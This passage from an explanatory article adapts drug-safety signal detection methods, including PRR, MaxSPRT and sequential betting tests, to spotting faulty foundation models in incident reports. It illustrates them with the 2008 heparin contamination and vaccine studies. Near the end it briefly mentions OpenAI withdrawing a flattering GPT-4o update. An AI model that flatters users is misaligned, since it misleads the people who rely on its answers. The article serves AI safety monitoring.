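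Evans and colleagues applied their rule to the 15 newly marketed UK drugs with the most reports and found 481 signals from 1996 to 1998. On further evaluation, 70% were known side effects, 13% were probably due to the patients' illness, and 17%, or about 80, needed more investigation. The large share of known side effects is reassuring, because it shows that the method finds real ones. It also meant that reviewers could set aside more than 300 signals by checking them against existing knowledge of side effects. No comparable list of known faults exists for foundation models, so the first people to screen AI reports would have to investigate nearly everything they flagged.

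### How coding changes the table

Every count so far depends on someone having sorted the reports by type of harm. Drug regulators use the MedDRA dictionary for this, and the European Medicines Agency recommends screening at MedDRA's second most detailed level, which has performed well in tests. AI has no agreed dictionary. Sidhu and colleagues describe one scheme in use, the MIT AI Risk Repository's, which has seven domains and 24 subdomains. That is very coarse compared with the 952 events in DuMouchel's table.

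The same reports about model M can produce very different results depending on the codes.

| How coders sort the reports | Model M | Other models | PRR | Meets the rule of Evans and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code for dangerous doses | 24 of 600 | 94 of 9,400 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Twelve narrow codes, one for each class of medicine | 2 of 600 in each | About 8 of 9,400 in each | About 4 | No, too few cases |
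| One broad code for all wrong information | 144 of 600 | 1,974 of 9,400 | 1.1 | No, ratio too low |
| Half of M's vendors use another code | 12 of 600 | 94 of 9,400 | 2.0 | Only just |

Twelve narrow codes scatter the cases just as twelve products did. The broad code groups too much together. The calculation assumes that a fifth of all reports on any model complain of some other factual error, and these hide the excess of dangerous doses. In the last row the analyst made no mistake, but six vendors filed their cases under "hallucination" while everyone else wrote "dangerous dose". If one more vendor had done the same, the ratio would have fallen below 2.

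Differences in vocabulary can also create a false signal. If model M's vendors usually write "hallucination" and other vendors write "wrong answer", M will appear to hallucinate unusually often even if every model makes mistakes equally often. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a guide to the method, lists inaccurate coding among the biases that affect whether a signal appears, and recommends quality control before the analysis.

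When deciding which codes to merge, the European Medicines Agency treats two terms as synonyms if someone reporting on a single patient, without a specialist's opinion, could not be expected to know which to choose. This test would suit AI well. A user can see that a chatbot gave a dangerous dose but can't tell whether the model invented it, misread a leaflet or retrieved an outdated one. Those three would count as one harm for screening, and investigators could separate them later. "Hallucination" is a bad code for users' reports because it describes a cause they cannot observe.

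Coding schemes also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a scheme that sorts incidents by technology and predates transformers, the design behind today's language models. It would now put most incidents under "other". If a database keeps the original text of each report, someone can recode everything when the scheme changes, and a language model could probably do most of the recoding. But an analyst who can recode easily may be tempted to try different groupings until one gives a signal. Each attempt is another test, with another chance of a false alarm, so the analyst should settle the codes before looking at any ratios.

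### Has anyone tried this on AI incidents?

No published disproportionality analysis appears to compare foundation models using AI incident data. The survey by Sidhu and colleagues covers studies that look for recurring harms, trace the causes of single incidents or compare real failures with what developers expected, but it mentions no such analysis.

Some work comes close to measuring this. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) tests whether some group of people, rather than some model, is over-represented among the reports about a system. Other researchers have borrowed from epidemiology to interpret the number of AI incidents over time. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that raw counts do not separate how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI and how often that use does harm. It tests its method on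 conversational AI and self-harm, and finds that even the imperfect public data allow a meaningful analysis. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses counts as a noisy signal to infer what phase a type of incident has reached. Either approach could show that a problem is growing, but neither identifies the model responsible.

The existing databases would be difficult to use for this measurement. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the AI Incident Database with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports about them. In one incident, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent, 24 workers went to hospital, and 54 needed treatment. An analyst could count this as one incident, as two or more reports, or as 54 people. Counting reports would mostly measure press interest. Counting incidents would be fairer, but in a table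 of 20 models and 24 types of harm, 815 incidents would average fewer than two per cell.

Combining databases would help only a little. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which had 657 and 905 entries respectively in May 2024, have different data fields and structures. They presumably also cover many of the same events. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concludes that some uncertainty about causes, severity and the systems' technical details is unavoidable, which is a problem for a table whose rows are technical details.

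A deeper objection to using news is that journalists choose events because they are unusual. The method assumes that reports about everything else show how often a harm normally comes up. Ordinary complaints can show this roughly, but news reports cannot.

A model provider may be best placed to try the method first, especially one that already takes vendors' reports under the EU's code of practice. A provider knows which version answered each request and could apply one set of codes to every complaint. Its table would have no rows for competitors' models, so it would have to compare each of its versions with the others. This comparison could show that an update had introduced a fault, but a fault present in every version would have a ratio of about 1.

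## What missing or wrong model names do to the statistics

The ratio of 4.0 for model M and dangerous doses was calculated as if every report had the right model name. In practice many reports will have no model name, and some will have the wrong one. Wrong names usually damage the statistics far more than missing names do.

Suppose that only a quarter of the 600 reports about M name it. The analyst cannot tell which model the other 450 are about and counts them with "all other models". M now has 150 reports, six of them about dangerous doses, which is still 4%. The rest of the database now includes M's other 18 cases, so it has 112 dangerous doses in 9,850 reports, or 1.14%. The PRR falls only from 4 to 3.5, but it is now based on six cases instead of 24.

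Now suppose that a tenth of the reports about other models also name M by mistake, perhaps because M is famous and people assume that every chatbot runs on it. M gains 940 reports, about nine of them on dangerous doses. The share of M's reports that concern dangerous doses drops to 1.4%, against 1.15% for everything else. The PRR is then 1.2, which is too low to count as a signal.

| Model names | Reports credited to M | Dangerous doses among them | PRR (95% interval) |
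|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 600 | 24 | 4.0 (2.6 to 6.2) |
| Three quarters of M's are missing | 150 | 6 | 3.5 (1.6 to 7.9) |
| A tenth of the other reports wrongly name M | 1,540 | 33 | 2.2 (1.5 to 3.2) |
| Both errors | 1,090 | 15 | 1.2 (0.7 to 2.1) |

### Why false credit does more damage than missing names

Let *s* be the share of M's reports that name M, and *f* the share of other models' reports that name M by mistake. Let π be M's true share of all reports (0.06 here) and *R* the true PRR. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* rewrites a two-by-two table with error rates like these, and the same step gives the PRR that the analyst will see. Each row of the table is now a mixture. The fraction of reports truly about M is

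*v* = *s*π / [*s*π + *f*(1 − π)] in the row labelled M, and

*w* = (1 − *s*)π / [(1 − *s*)π + (1 − *f*)(1 − π)] in the row for all other models.

Reports truly about M mention the harm *R* times as often as the others, so

observed PRR = [1 + *v*(*R* − 1)] / [1 + *w*(*R* − 1)]

If names are only missing, *f* is 0 and *v* stays at 1. The PRR then falls only because of *w*, the share of reports counted as everyone else's that are really M's, and *w* cannot exceed π. Even if nearly all of M's names were missing, the PRR would not fall below 4/(1 + 0.06 × 3), or about 3.4.

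Reports wrongly attributed to M lower *v*, which has no such floor. The other models have almost 16 times as many reports as M, so misattributing 1% of them to M adds 94 unrelated reports to M's row. If only 150 of M's own reports name it, an error rate of 1.6% makes half the row false.

For a dominant model, by contrast, missing names distort the PRR more than wrong ones. If M accounted for 60% of all reports, losing three quarters of its names would cut the PRR from 4.0 to 1.5, while wrongly crediting M with 10% of the other reports would cut it only to 3.8. *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification* derives the same rule for vaccine studies, where missing real vaccinations matters most when many people are vaccinated, and wrongly recording people as vaccinated matters most when few are.

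Most foundation models will each have a small share of the reports, so for most of them a blank model name is better than a guess. A form should let the reporter answer "don't know", and a fingerprinting tool should return "none of these" when the match is weak.

Missing and wrong names also slow detection. *The effect of exposure misclassification in spontaneous ADR reports* (2016) simulated reports about biologics that named the wrong product, and concluded that such errors can delay the discovery of a risk, especially when the link between drug and harm is weak. In a poorly labelled database, a model that raised the risk of a harm by half would therefore be much harder to detect than one that raised it fourfold.

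An analyst who knows both error rates can correct the table on average. The number of dangerous doses truly about M is the number in M's row minus *f* times the total number of dangerous doses, all divided by *s* − *f*. With both errors, this is (15.4 − 11.8)/0.15, which recovers the original 24. But dividing by such a small number magnifies chance variation in the count. If M's row contained 12 cases, the estimate would be about one, and if it contained 18, the estimate would be 41. The analyst would also need to measure the error rates, for example by checking a few hundred reports against vendors' records.

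All of this assumes that people reporting a dangerous dose name the wrong model exactly as often as people reporting anything else. Epidemiologists call this non-differential misclassification. *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, from the EU's food safety agency (EFSA), says that it pulls a ratio towards 1, with some exceptions. *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies* adds that, in simple cases, such misclassification makes real effects harder to detect but is not expected to produce more false alarms.

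Publicity can make this assumption false. Suppose M is no worse than other models, with six dangerous doses in its 600 reports. A newspaper then blames M for a poisoning, and nine of the 94 people who got a dangerous dose from another model report it as M's. These wrong names raise M's PRR from 1.0 to 2.7, which is enough to meet the rule of Evans and colleagues and create a false signal. Before acting on a signal, an analyst should therefore check how the model was identified in the reports behind it.

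### What fingerprinting errors do to the ratio

In the trials by Li and colleagues, fingerprinting named the right model first 80.6% of the time. To see what this would do to the example, assume that:

- the analyst fingerprints the product behind every report;
- the database covers the same 27 models as the list of candidates;
- the method is equally accurate for all of them;
- wrong guesses fall evenly on the other 26 models;
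- errors have nothing to do with the type of harm.

Of M's 600 reports, 484 remain under its name. Of the 9,400 reports about other models, 19.4% are assigned to the wrong name, but only one twenty-sixth of those go to M. That adds 0.75% of the 9,400, or about 70 reports, to M's row, which then has 20 dangerous doses in 554 reports and a PRR of 3.5. An error rate of nearly one in five has little effect here because the errors are spread across so many names.

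The even spread is the weakest of these assumptions. The candidates included four Llama models and three Gemma models, and a method that compares wording seems more likely to confuse models from the same family. Suppose that M has a sibling with 100 reports, one of them about a dangerous dose, and that the method confuses these two models only with each other. It would assign about 116 of M's reports to the sibling, including between four and five about dangerous doses. The sibling's PRR would rise from 0.8 to 2.4, with a chi-squared value just above 4. On average, then, a harmless model would meet the rule for a signal. M's own PRR would fall only slightly, to 3.7.

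Analysts can avoid this problem by calculating the PRR for the model family before calculating it for each member. M and its sibling together have 25 dangerous doses in 700 reports and a PRR of 3.6, however often the method confuses the two. Storing the method's top three guesses also helps, because they included the right model in 90.3% of the trials. An analyst could then repeat the calculation with the second and third names and check whether the signal remains.

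Errors will also affect many reports at once, because every report about a product gets its model name from the same fingerprint. Suppose one popular app runs on another model and has 2,000 reports, 20 of them about dangerous doses. If it is mislabeled as M, the PRR drops from 4.0 to 1.7. Before trusting any ratio, an analyst should ask the vendors of the largest products to confirm which models they use.

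### Finding a common source when nobody names the model

If hardly any reports name a model, the analyst can look for the same unusual complaint from vendors that have nothing obvious in common. Suppose that people report doubled doses of a once-daily blood thinner about once a week across all AI products. If the cases are independent, five or more in one week should happen by chance about once in five years. But an analyst tracking 100 equally common complaints would see such a week for one of them roughly every three weeks, so a threshold of five would produce too many false alarms. Eight or more cases in a week would occur by chance for any of the 100 only about once in 19 years.

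The similarity of complaints matters as much as their number. A complaint like "The chatbot was wrong about my medicine" could have many causes. If four products from four companies give the same wrong dose in almost the same sentence, the errors probably have a common source, though it could be a shared leaflet or safety filter instead of the model.

The analyst can then compare the start of the cluster with the dates on which providers released or updated their models. This is useful for making a shortlist of models, but it is weak evidence by itself because releases are so frequent. If providers together make one release a week on average, a cluster that begins on a random date has a 63% chance of starting within a week after one.

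Investigators then trace the products back to their suppliers by asking the vendor of each affected product which model and version it was running that week. They ask the same about similar products without complaints. Twenty of each would mean only 40 enquiries. If nearly all the affected products and few of the others used one model, that model is the leading suspect, even though no user named it. Public health investigators used this approach when contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, made dialysis patients ill.

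### The heparin outbreak of 2007 and 2008

On 4 January 2008, two children on dialysis at St. Louis Children's Hospital had sudden, life-threatening allergic reactions. Alexis Elward, the infection specialist who investigated, first suspected the dialysis tubing. Washington University's *Drama in the Dialysis Unit* says records showed two similar incidents in November. The hospital moved the clinic and replaced the equipment, water sources and medicines, including the brand of heparin. This protected the children, but because the hospital changed everything at once, it could not tell what had caused the reactions. Elward also knew that one hospital had too few cases to find the cause statistically.

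The hospital alerted other dialysis units and the authorities, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). CDC asked kidney specialists around the country about similar cases. Within two days, a dialysis supply company told CDC that it had received about 50 such reports from six states in the previous fortnight, according to CDC's *Acute Allergic-Type Reactions Among Patients Undergoing Hemodialysis* (2008). A second supply company had known of reactions as early as 10 December. The companies already had reports showing the pattern, but it came to light because a hospital found its own cases unusual and asked about them.

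CDC then wrote a case definition so that everyone would count the same thing. A confirmed case was a severe allergic reaction with hives or swelling, particularly of the face, mouth or throat. A probable case had at least two of six groups of symptoms, such as low blood pressure or nausea. By 30 January CDC had 65 cases in 53 patients at 19 facilities in 12 states. The patients had used dialysis filters from four companies, and the most common make accounted for only 40% of cases. In 94% of cases, the patient had received heparin made by Baxter.

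To test the link, CDC researchers compared 21 facilities that had reported reactions with 23 that had not. All of the affected facilities had Baxter's heparin, compared with 4% of the others, according to NEJM Clinician's summary. The researchers compared facilities partly because hospitals did not routinely record which lot, or batch, of heparin each patient received. Of the 130 reactions for which they had information on lots, 98.5% occurred at a facility that had contaminated heparin in stock. When a user's complaint doesn't name a model, investigators could similarly use the vendor's record of which model it ran that week.

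The most detailed timeline is in GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), a review by the US Congress's audit office.

| Date | Event | Days since first known reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2007 | First reaction in St. Louis | 0 |
| 7 January 2008 | CDC learns of the cluster | 49 |
| 9 January | CDC tells FDA of a possible link to Baxter's heparin | 51 |
| 17 January | Baxter recalls nine lots | 59 |
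| 23 January | FDA knows who supplied Baxter's active ingredient | 65 |
| 29 February | Baxter recalls all its heparin vials | 102 |
| 17 March | FDA identifies the contaminant | 119 |

Nearly half of this time passed before CDC heard anything. CDC then identified a suspect product in two days. The wider recall took much longer because Baxter made about half of the country's heparin, and FDA first had to make sure another company could replace that supply. Withdrawing a foundation model that hundreds of products depend on could involve a similar delay.

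Baxter bought its active ingredient from Scientific Protein Laboratories (SPL), which had plants in Wisconsin and China. Two comparisons suggested that the problem came from the supply chain rather than Baxter's own factory. Baxter also sold pre-mixed bags containing heparin from a different source, and FDA (2008) had received no reports of reactions to them. In early March, Pharmaceutical Technology reported that dialysis patients in Germany had fallen ill after using another company's heparin.

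Later that month SPL warned another customer, B. Braun, that one lot of its ingredient contained the contaminant. B. Braun recalled 23 lots of finished product although it had received no reports of harm, according to DAIC (2008). The main benefit of tracing a fault to a supplier is that a company can act before its own customers are hurt. A model provider could warn its vendors in the same way.

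The contaminant was oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), a cheap substance that resembles heparin. Nobody found out who had added it. GAO reports that FDA's request to conduct a criminal investigation in China failed, and that Chinese officials denied the contamination happened there. Nelson (2008) testified to Congress that contaminated heparin from about 12 Chinese sources had reached manufacturers in 11 countries.

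Missing product names made deaths from contaminated heparin hard to count. FDA examined 94 reports of deaths after heparin, and GAO found that only 13 gave a lot number. Of the 46 reports submitted voluntarily, 28 did not name the manufacturer. FDA judged that heparin had probably caused three of the deaths, but it could not tell whether the heparin in those cases was contaminated. Many of the patients had also been very ill. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* attributes 81 deaths and 785 serious reports to the contamination, but the individual reports do not support such an exact count.

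A country could have contaminated heparin without receiving complaints. By March, at least ten countries had found OSCS in their supplies, but only the United States and Germany had seen a rise in reactions. GAO cites researchers who thought that differences in the type of heparin, how doctors gave it and the reporting systems might explain this. For example, American doctors tended to give a large dose quickly, which is riskier. A fault in a foundation model could likewise harm only users of products that send the model certain questions, so a vendor's product may have the fault even if nobody has complained.

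### What replaces the laboratory test

Chemists could compare suspect heparin with good heparin. *Oversulfated chondroitin sulfate is a contaminant in heparin* (Guerrini, Beccati and colleagues, 2008) reports the contaminant's structure, worked out from lots linked to reactions. *Contaminated heparin associated with adverse clinical events* (Kishimoto, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2008) reports tests of suspect lots alongside control lots. Both the contaminated heparin and a laboratory-made version of the contaminant lowered blood pressure in pigs, according to HealthDay's *Heparin Contaminant Activates Contact System*.

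For AI, the closest equivalent is to replay the conversation. An investigator sends the exact input behind a complaint to the suspected model version, the version before it and unrelated models. Each needs many runs, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the suspected version makes the error in 2% of runs, the investigator needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A vendor that gets good answers in three tries has therefore learned very little. If the error does recur, the investigator still has to separate the model's effect from that of the vendor's instructions and documents before blaming the model.

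Replay depends on having kept the right material. Heparin makers had kept old samples, and tests on them in 2008 showed that contaminated crude heparin had entered the supply by May 2006, about 18 months before the St. Louis cases. Replay with AI requires the saved input and configuration, and the provider must also keep the old model version in working order.

The contaminated heparin had passed the official US potency test, according to *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis* (Szajek, Chess and colleagues, 2016). New identity tests followed within three months. Similarly, once investigators can reproduce an AI error, the provider can add the input that caused it to the tests it runs before each release.

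### Why staggered upgrades blur the timing

Looking for a week with many complaints works best when all the products switch to a new model at the same time. But some vendors switch on the day the provider updates the model, others switch weeks or months later, and some never upgrade.

Suppose a new version has a fault, and each of 40 vendors receives one complaint about it every four weeks after upgrading. If all 40 upgrade on the same day, complaints jump from none to ten a week. If two upgrade each week, the weekly total grows by about half a complaint each week and takes 20 weeks to reach ten. An analyst could easily mistake that slow rise for growing use of AI.

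*A urokinase-associated outbreak of Ralstonia mannitolilytica bloodstream infections in haemodialysis patients* describes how dialysis patients in north-eastern Italy caught bloodstream infections in 2023 from one contaminated batch of urokinase, a drug that clears blocked catheters. The hospitals had used the batch at different times, and the first cases at the four hospitals were spread over about nine weeks. Timing alone would hardly have connected the cases, but the patients all had the same bacterium. An equally distinctive error, such as the same invented drug name, could connect complaints about AI products that arrive months apart.

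Once investigators know when each vendor upgraded, they can count weeks from that date instead of using calendar dates. In the example with 40 vendors, the sudden jump reappears. The staggered upgrades then help, because vendors that have not yet upgraded serve as a comparison group. If complaints begin soon after each vendor's switch, whether in March or June, a news story or a seasonal change is an unlikely explanation.

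## Testing repeatedly as reports arrive

The calculations so far assume that the analyst looks at the data once. A regulator would want to look every week, because a fault could hurt many people while it waited for a year's reports. But if the analyst repeats an ordinary test every week and acts on the first positive result, the chance of a false alarm rises well above the test's nominal 5%.

The numbers fluctuate randomly as reports accumulate, so each check is another chance to mistake a random high for a real harm. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* calculates how often repeated tests at the 5% level will find a difference between two identical treatments. The probability of at least one false positive is 14% after five checks, 32% after 50 and 37% after 100, and it reaches 100% with unlimited checks.

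A single check of the 4,000 pairs in the earlier example would produce about 100 false alarms. If a regulator checked a new database every week for a year, about 640 pairs would look too high at some point, even if all the models were equally safe.

An ordinary threshold rule may be good enough for monitoring one or two harms. *Early signal detection of adverse events following influenza vaccination* applied the usual thresholds for the PRR and chi-squared to Australian flu vaccine reports each week. The rule detected two known problems 15 and 11 days before the actual alerts. Its only other signals came in the first two weeks of the 2011 season, presumably when there were few reports.

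### The test used for vaccines

Sequential tests use a stricter threshold, so that the total risk of a false alarm across all the checks stays at the chosen level. The best-known one in vaccine safety is the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT). The analyst first calculates μ, the number of cases that would normally have occurred by now among the people vaccinated. If the actual number, *c*, is higher, the test statistic is

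μ − *c* + *c* ln(*c*/μ)

The log-likelihood ratio measures how much better a raised risk explains the data than the normal risk does. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives a threshold of 3.63 for monitoring that continues until 20 cases would be expected. If two cases would be expected so far, six cases give a statistic of 2.6 and seven give 3.8, so the seventh case produces a signal. An ordinary test done once would need six cases, so continuous checking requires one more case in this example.

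US researchers run this test on health records, often weekly. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025) describes an early success, the discovery that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox raised the risk of seizures. It also reports that early data on the shingles vaccine Shingrix suggested a fivefold risk of a nerve disorder, but the increase did not last. Gandhi and colleagues found no recent studies that used this monitoring for products other than vaccines. One reason is that a vaccine's side effects usually appear soon after a dose, so researchers know when to look for them. It is harder to know when to look for harms from a medicine taken daily or a chatbot used every day.

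MaxSPRT can also work on spontaneous reports. *Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing* (Kelly, Stanford and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Australian reports about pelvic mesh, an implant that caused some women severe pain. MaxSPRT could have given a signal in 2014, three years before the regulator withdrew the devices for treating prolapse. In simulations with no real difference between devices, it raised false alarms less than 0.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for a PRR that was also adjusted for repeated checks. But in other simulations, MaxSPRT was more likely to signal late.

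### A test for over-represented groups

MaxSPRT requires the normal rate of the harm, and nobody knows how often chatbots normally recommend a dangerous dose. Dai, Gradu, Raji and Recht designed a test that avoids this requirement in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*. They wanted to find out whether a system harms some groups of people more than others, using only reports and each group's share of the people exposed to the system. The test has four steps:

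1. **Find the shares.** For each group, the analyst needs μ<sup>0</sup>, its share of everyone exposed.
2. **Choose a factor, β.** The test checks whether the group's share of reports is more than β times μ<sup>0</sup>. For a group with 6% of the users and a β of 2, the cutoff is 12% of reports.
3. **Update a running statistic** for every group each time a report arrives.
4. **Flag a group** if its statistic passes a threshold that allows for both the repeated checks and the number of groups.

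The simpler version of the statistic is the number of reports from the group. After *t* reports in total, the analyst flags the group if its count is above

*t*βμ<sup>0</sup> + *C* √(2.07 *t* ln[*k*(2 + log<sub>2</sub> *t*)<sup>2</sup>/α])

where *k* is the number of groups and α is the acceptable probability of ever flagging any group wrongly. The first term is the count at the cutoff, and the second is a margin for chance. Setting *C* to ½ makes the guarantee exact for any number of reports. Setting it to √(βμ<sup>0</sup>(1 − βμ<sup>0</sup>)) usually makes the margin smaller and the test faster, but the guarantee is then only approximate until there are many reports.

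In the other version, the analyst starts with an imaginary dollar for each group and bets that each new report will come from that group. If it does, the analyst multiplies the money by 1 + λ(1 − βμ<sup>0</sup>), and if not, by 1 − λβμ<sup>0</sup>. The stake, λ, is between 0 and 1, and an algorithm adjusts it after each report. The analyst flags the group when its money passes *k*/α dollars.

This controls false alarms because the bet is fair at best when the group's true share of reports is no more than βμ<sup>0</sup>, so the money does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, a dollar wagered this way has at most a 1 in *x* chance of reaching *x* dollars, however long the betting continues. With 29 groups and an α of 10%, the threshold is $290. Each harmless group has at most a 1 in 290 chance of reaching it, so the chance that any of them does is at most 10%. Dividing the permitted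 error among the groups in this way is called a Bonferroni correction. The proof for the counting version combines many such bets and finds the count at which their total winnings pass the threshold.

The analyst can therefore check after every report and stop at any time. However, Sokolova (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, found that a betting test was less likely to detect a real effect than a test with checks planned in advance. A regulator that will always check the data at fixed intervals might prefer the planned test, though Silva and Kulldorff recommend that safety monitors test whenever new data arrive.

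### Results on vaccines and mortgages

Dai, Gradu and colleagues first ran the test on US reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order they arrived in 2021. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and estimated each group's share from vaccination records. They set β at 2, assuming that no group would send mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. They also tried higher values.

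All versions flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. The table gives the number of myocarditis reports received from all groups by the time of each flag.

| Version | Men 18–29, β = 2 | Men 18–29, β = 3 | Boys 12–17, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, approximate guarantee | 34 (22 February) | 70 (30 March) | 256 (10 May) |
| Counting, exact guarantee | 69 (28 March) | 111 (20 April) | 530 (30 May) |
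| Betting | 61 (23 March) | 80 (5 April) | 241 (8 May) |

Boys came later partly because the United States did not authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May. The researchers shuffled the reports into 100 random orders. By the hundredth report, the approximate version had flagged a group in all 100 orders, the betting version in about 80, and the exact counting version in about 20.

These are fast results for a serious harm, but the researchers already knew that myocarditis was the problem. In early 2021, someone would have needed a reason to test for myocarditis, such as the case studies doctors were publishing. Testing hundreds of possible harms at once would have required a higher threshold.

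The second test used 2019 mortgage applications to three large US lenders. Journalists had already found racial disparities in approvals. Dai, Gradu and colleagues looked for groups in which lenders too often refused applicants with healthy finances, meaning low debts relative to income. They divided about 183,000 applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. Nobody had filed reports, so they simulated them under three assumptions: applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to report a refusal, everyone reported, or those with the least healthy finances were the most likely to report.

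With β at 1.2, the betting version raised its first flag after an average of 403 to 638 reports, depending on who reported. The flagged groups' true risk was 1.65 to 1.70 times the average. With β at 1.8, it needed 4,629 to 16,425 reports. The exact counting version sometimes failed to flag any group within 40,000 reports.

The approximate version was faster but more easily skewed by uneven reporting. When the least healthy applicants reported most and β was 1.6, the first group it flagged had an average true risk of only 1.05. The test correctly detected that the group was over-represented among the reports, but the group was hardly worse off than anyone else. Dai, Gradu and colleagues recommend the betting version, starting with a low β and raising it later, which does not invalidate the test.

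### Applying the test to an upstream model

Dai, Gradu and colleagues tested groups of people rather than upstream models, but they suggest that a group could be everyone who received a particular batch of a medicine. The AI equivalent is everyone who uses products built on model M. An analyst would collect all reports of one harm, such as dangerous doses, and compare M's share of those reports with M's share of usage.

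This comparison can reveal a model that is worse in every way, which the PRR can hardly do. It can also clear a model that the PRR flags. In the earlier example, M had a PRR of 4.0. If M handled 60 million of 160 million conversations, it would have 37.5% of usage but only 20% of the dangerous-dose reports, so this test would not flag it.

Now suppose M has 6% of usage and 18% of the reports, three times its share. Its users may be harmed more often, or they may simply report more readily. Dai, Gradu and colleagues separate these explanations with a simple bound. A group's share of reports divided by its share of users equals its relative risk (its rate of harm divided by the average rate) multiplied by its relative reporting (its reports per harmful event divided by the average). So if the group is over-represented by at least β, and its relative reporting is at most *b*,

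relative risk ≥ β/*b*

If M's users report at most 1.5 times as readily as average, their true relative risk is at least 3/1.5, or 2. Suppose there are a million users, 60,000 of them on M. Of the million, 10,000 are harmed and one in ten of those reports it, giving 1,000 reports. If M harms 1,200 of its users, which is twice the average rate, and 15% of them report it, M's users file 180 reports. That is 18% of all reports, three times M's 6% share of users.

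The relative reporting must also include mistaken reports. If M's users often blame it for harms that never happened, *b* will be higher and the guaranteed risk will be lower.

The 18% must also be M's long-run share of reports rather than a chance result. A test with β at 3 could not confirm it, because M would be exactly at the cutoff. A lower β can produce a flag, but the flag guarantees less. The table assumes the regulator tests 40 models with an α of 10% and sets the best stake from the start. The real algorithm has to learn the stake, so it would take longer.

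| β | Reports of this harm needed, all models together | Relative risk guaranteed if *b* is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | About 150 | 1.0 |
| 2 | About 400 | 1.3 |
| 2.5 | About 1,800 | 1.7 |

The first row would be a quick flag that does not prove harm, since people becoming more willing to report could explain all of it. A regulator could still use the flag as a reason to read the reports.

### Unknown and changing usage shares

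The test depends on knowing how much people use each model, and AI companies rarely publish this. Suppose the analyst believes that M has 6% of usage when it has 13%. If M is no worse than average and its users report at the average rate, it will receive 13% of the reports. With β at 2, the cutoff is 12%, so the test is certain to flag M eventually, and more data will only make this wrong result look more convincing.

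Sequential tests control errors from chance, but not errors from a bad baseline. In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2023), Schuemie, Bu and colleagues examined health records from after the 2009 swine flu vaccination. They used 93 negative controls, which are conditions the vaccine should not cause, such as a bruised toe. Comparing vaccinated people with patients from an earlier year tended to make the vaccine appear to raise the risk of even these conditions. Correcting for this bias changed the results more than correcting for repeated checks did.

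An AI regulator could run the same test on complaints about problems a model cannot cause, such as billing errors. If M's users also send three times their share of these complaints, either the usage figure is wrong or M's users report problems unusually often.

A baseline can also change during monitoring. When US researchers first tried weekly sequential tests on childhood vaccines, an older whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its gentler replacement, although earlier studies had led them to expect the opposite. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* attributes this result to a change in recorded seizure rates over time, most likely because data collection had improved.

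Analysts don't need usage shares if they compare a product with its own past. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), the forum analysis mentioned earlier, did this with 137,154 Reddit posts. Software sorted the posts by topic, and a sequential test checked whether the share about using ChatGPT as a therapist had risen more than 5% above its earlier level. The test could have raised an alert on 29 October 2024, about five months after GPT-4o's release and months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the issue.

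That result depended on good categories. When the researchers used the topics their software had learned from posts up to March 2023, the therapy test never raised an alert. Testing more topics at once usually delayed alerts by only a few weeks.

### Models that disappear before the test finishes

If all products together yield ten dangerous-dose reports a week, collecting 400 takes 40 weeks, and by then the provider may have replaced the version at fault. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update after about a week. GPT-4o itself lasted longer, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI replaced it as ChatGPT's default in August 2025 and set February 2026 as the end of API access.

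Combining all versions of a model gives the test more time, but reports about the good versions then dilute the evidence of a fault in one of them. Starting a new test for each version avoids this. To stop false alarms from adding up, the regulator can allow a false-alarm probability of 5% for the first version, 2.5% for the second, 1.25% for the third and so on, so the total never exceeds 10%. In the example with β at 2, each halving adds only about 46 reports to the number needed, which is a smaller loss than having to start each test with no evidence.

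A new model's share of usage may also go from nothing to 20% within weeks. The betting test can handle this if the analyst uses the share from the date of each conversation, so a March conversation reported in June gets the March share. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* notes that an AI incident can be reported days or months after it happens. According to Gandhi and colleagues, some vaccine studies have waited 12 weeks for their records to become complete, but 12 weeks could be a large part of an AI model's time on the market.

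### Reports that come in bursts

The simple form of the test treats each report as an independent draw, but real complaints often prompt others. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5, the Reddit forum received about 700 posts a day, compared with an average of 125 over the three years, and more than a quarter of that week's posts complained about the new model or the loss of the old one. News databases have a similar problem because they often hold several reports of one event.

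A sudden rise in reports is a problem only if it changes the mix of models, as when the burst is about one model, because the proof depends only on the chance that the next report is about M. In the example with β at 2, the best stake multiplies the money by 1.5 for each report about M. A single newspaper story could easily produce fifteen reports, and fifteen in a row about M turn $1 into $438, which passes the $400 threshold for 40 models.

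Removing duplicates corrects for several people reporting the same event, but not for publicity that leads M's users to report real but old harms they would otherwise have ignored. Their relative reporting may then rise from 1.5 to 5, so M being over-represented by a factor of 3 no longer shows any extra risk. An analyst could repeat the test without reports from the weeks after a major story to see whether the flag remains.

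### Model names that change after the test

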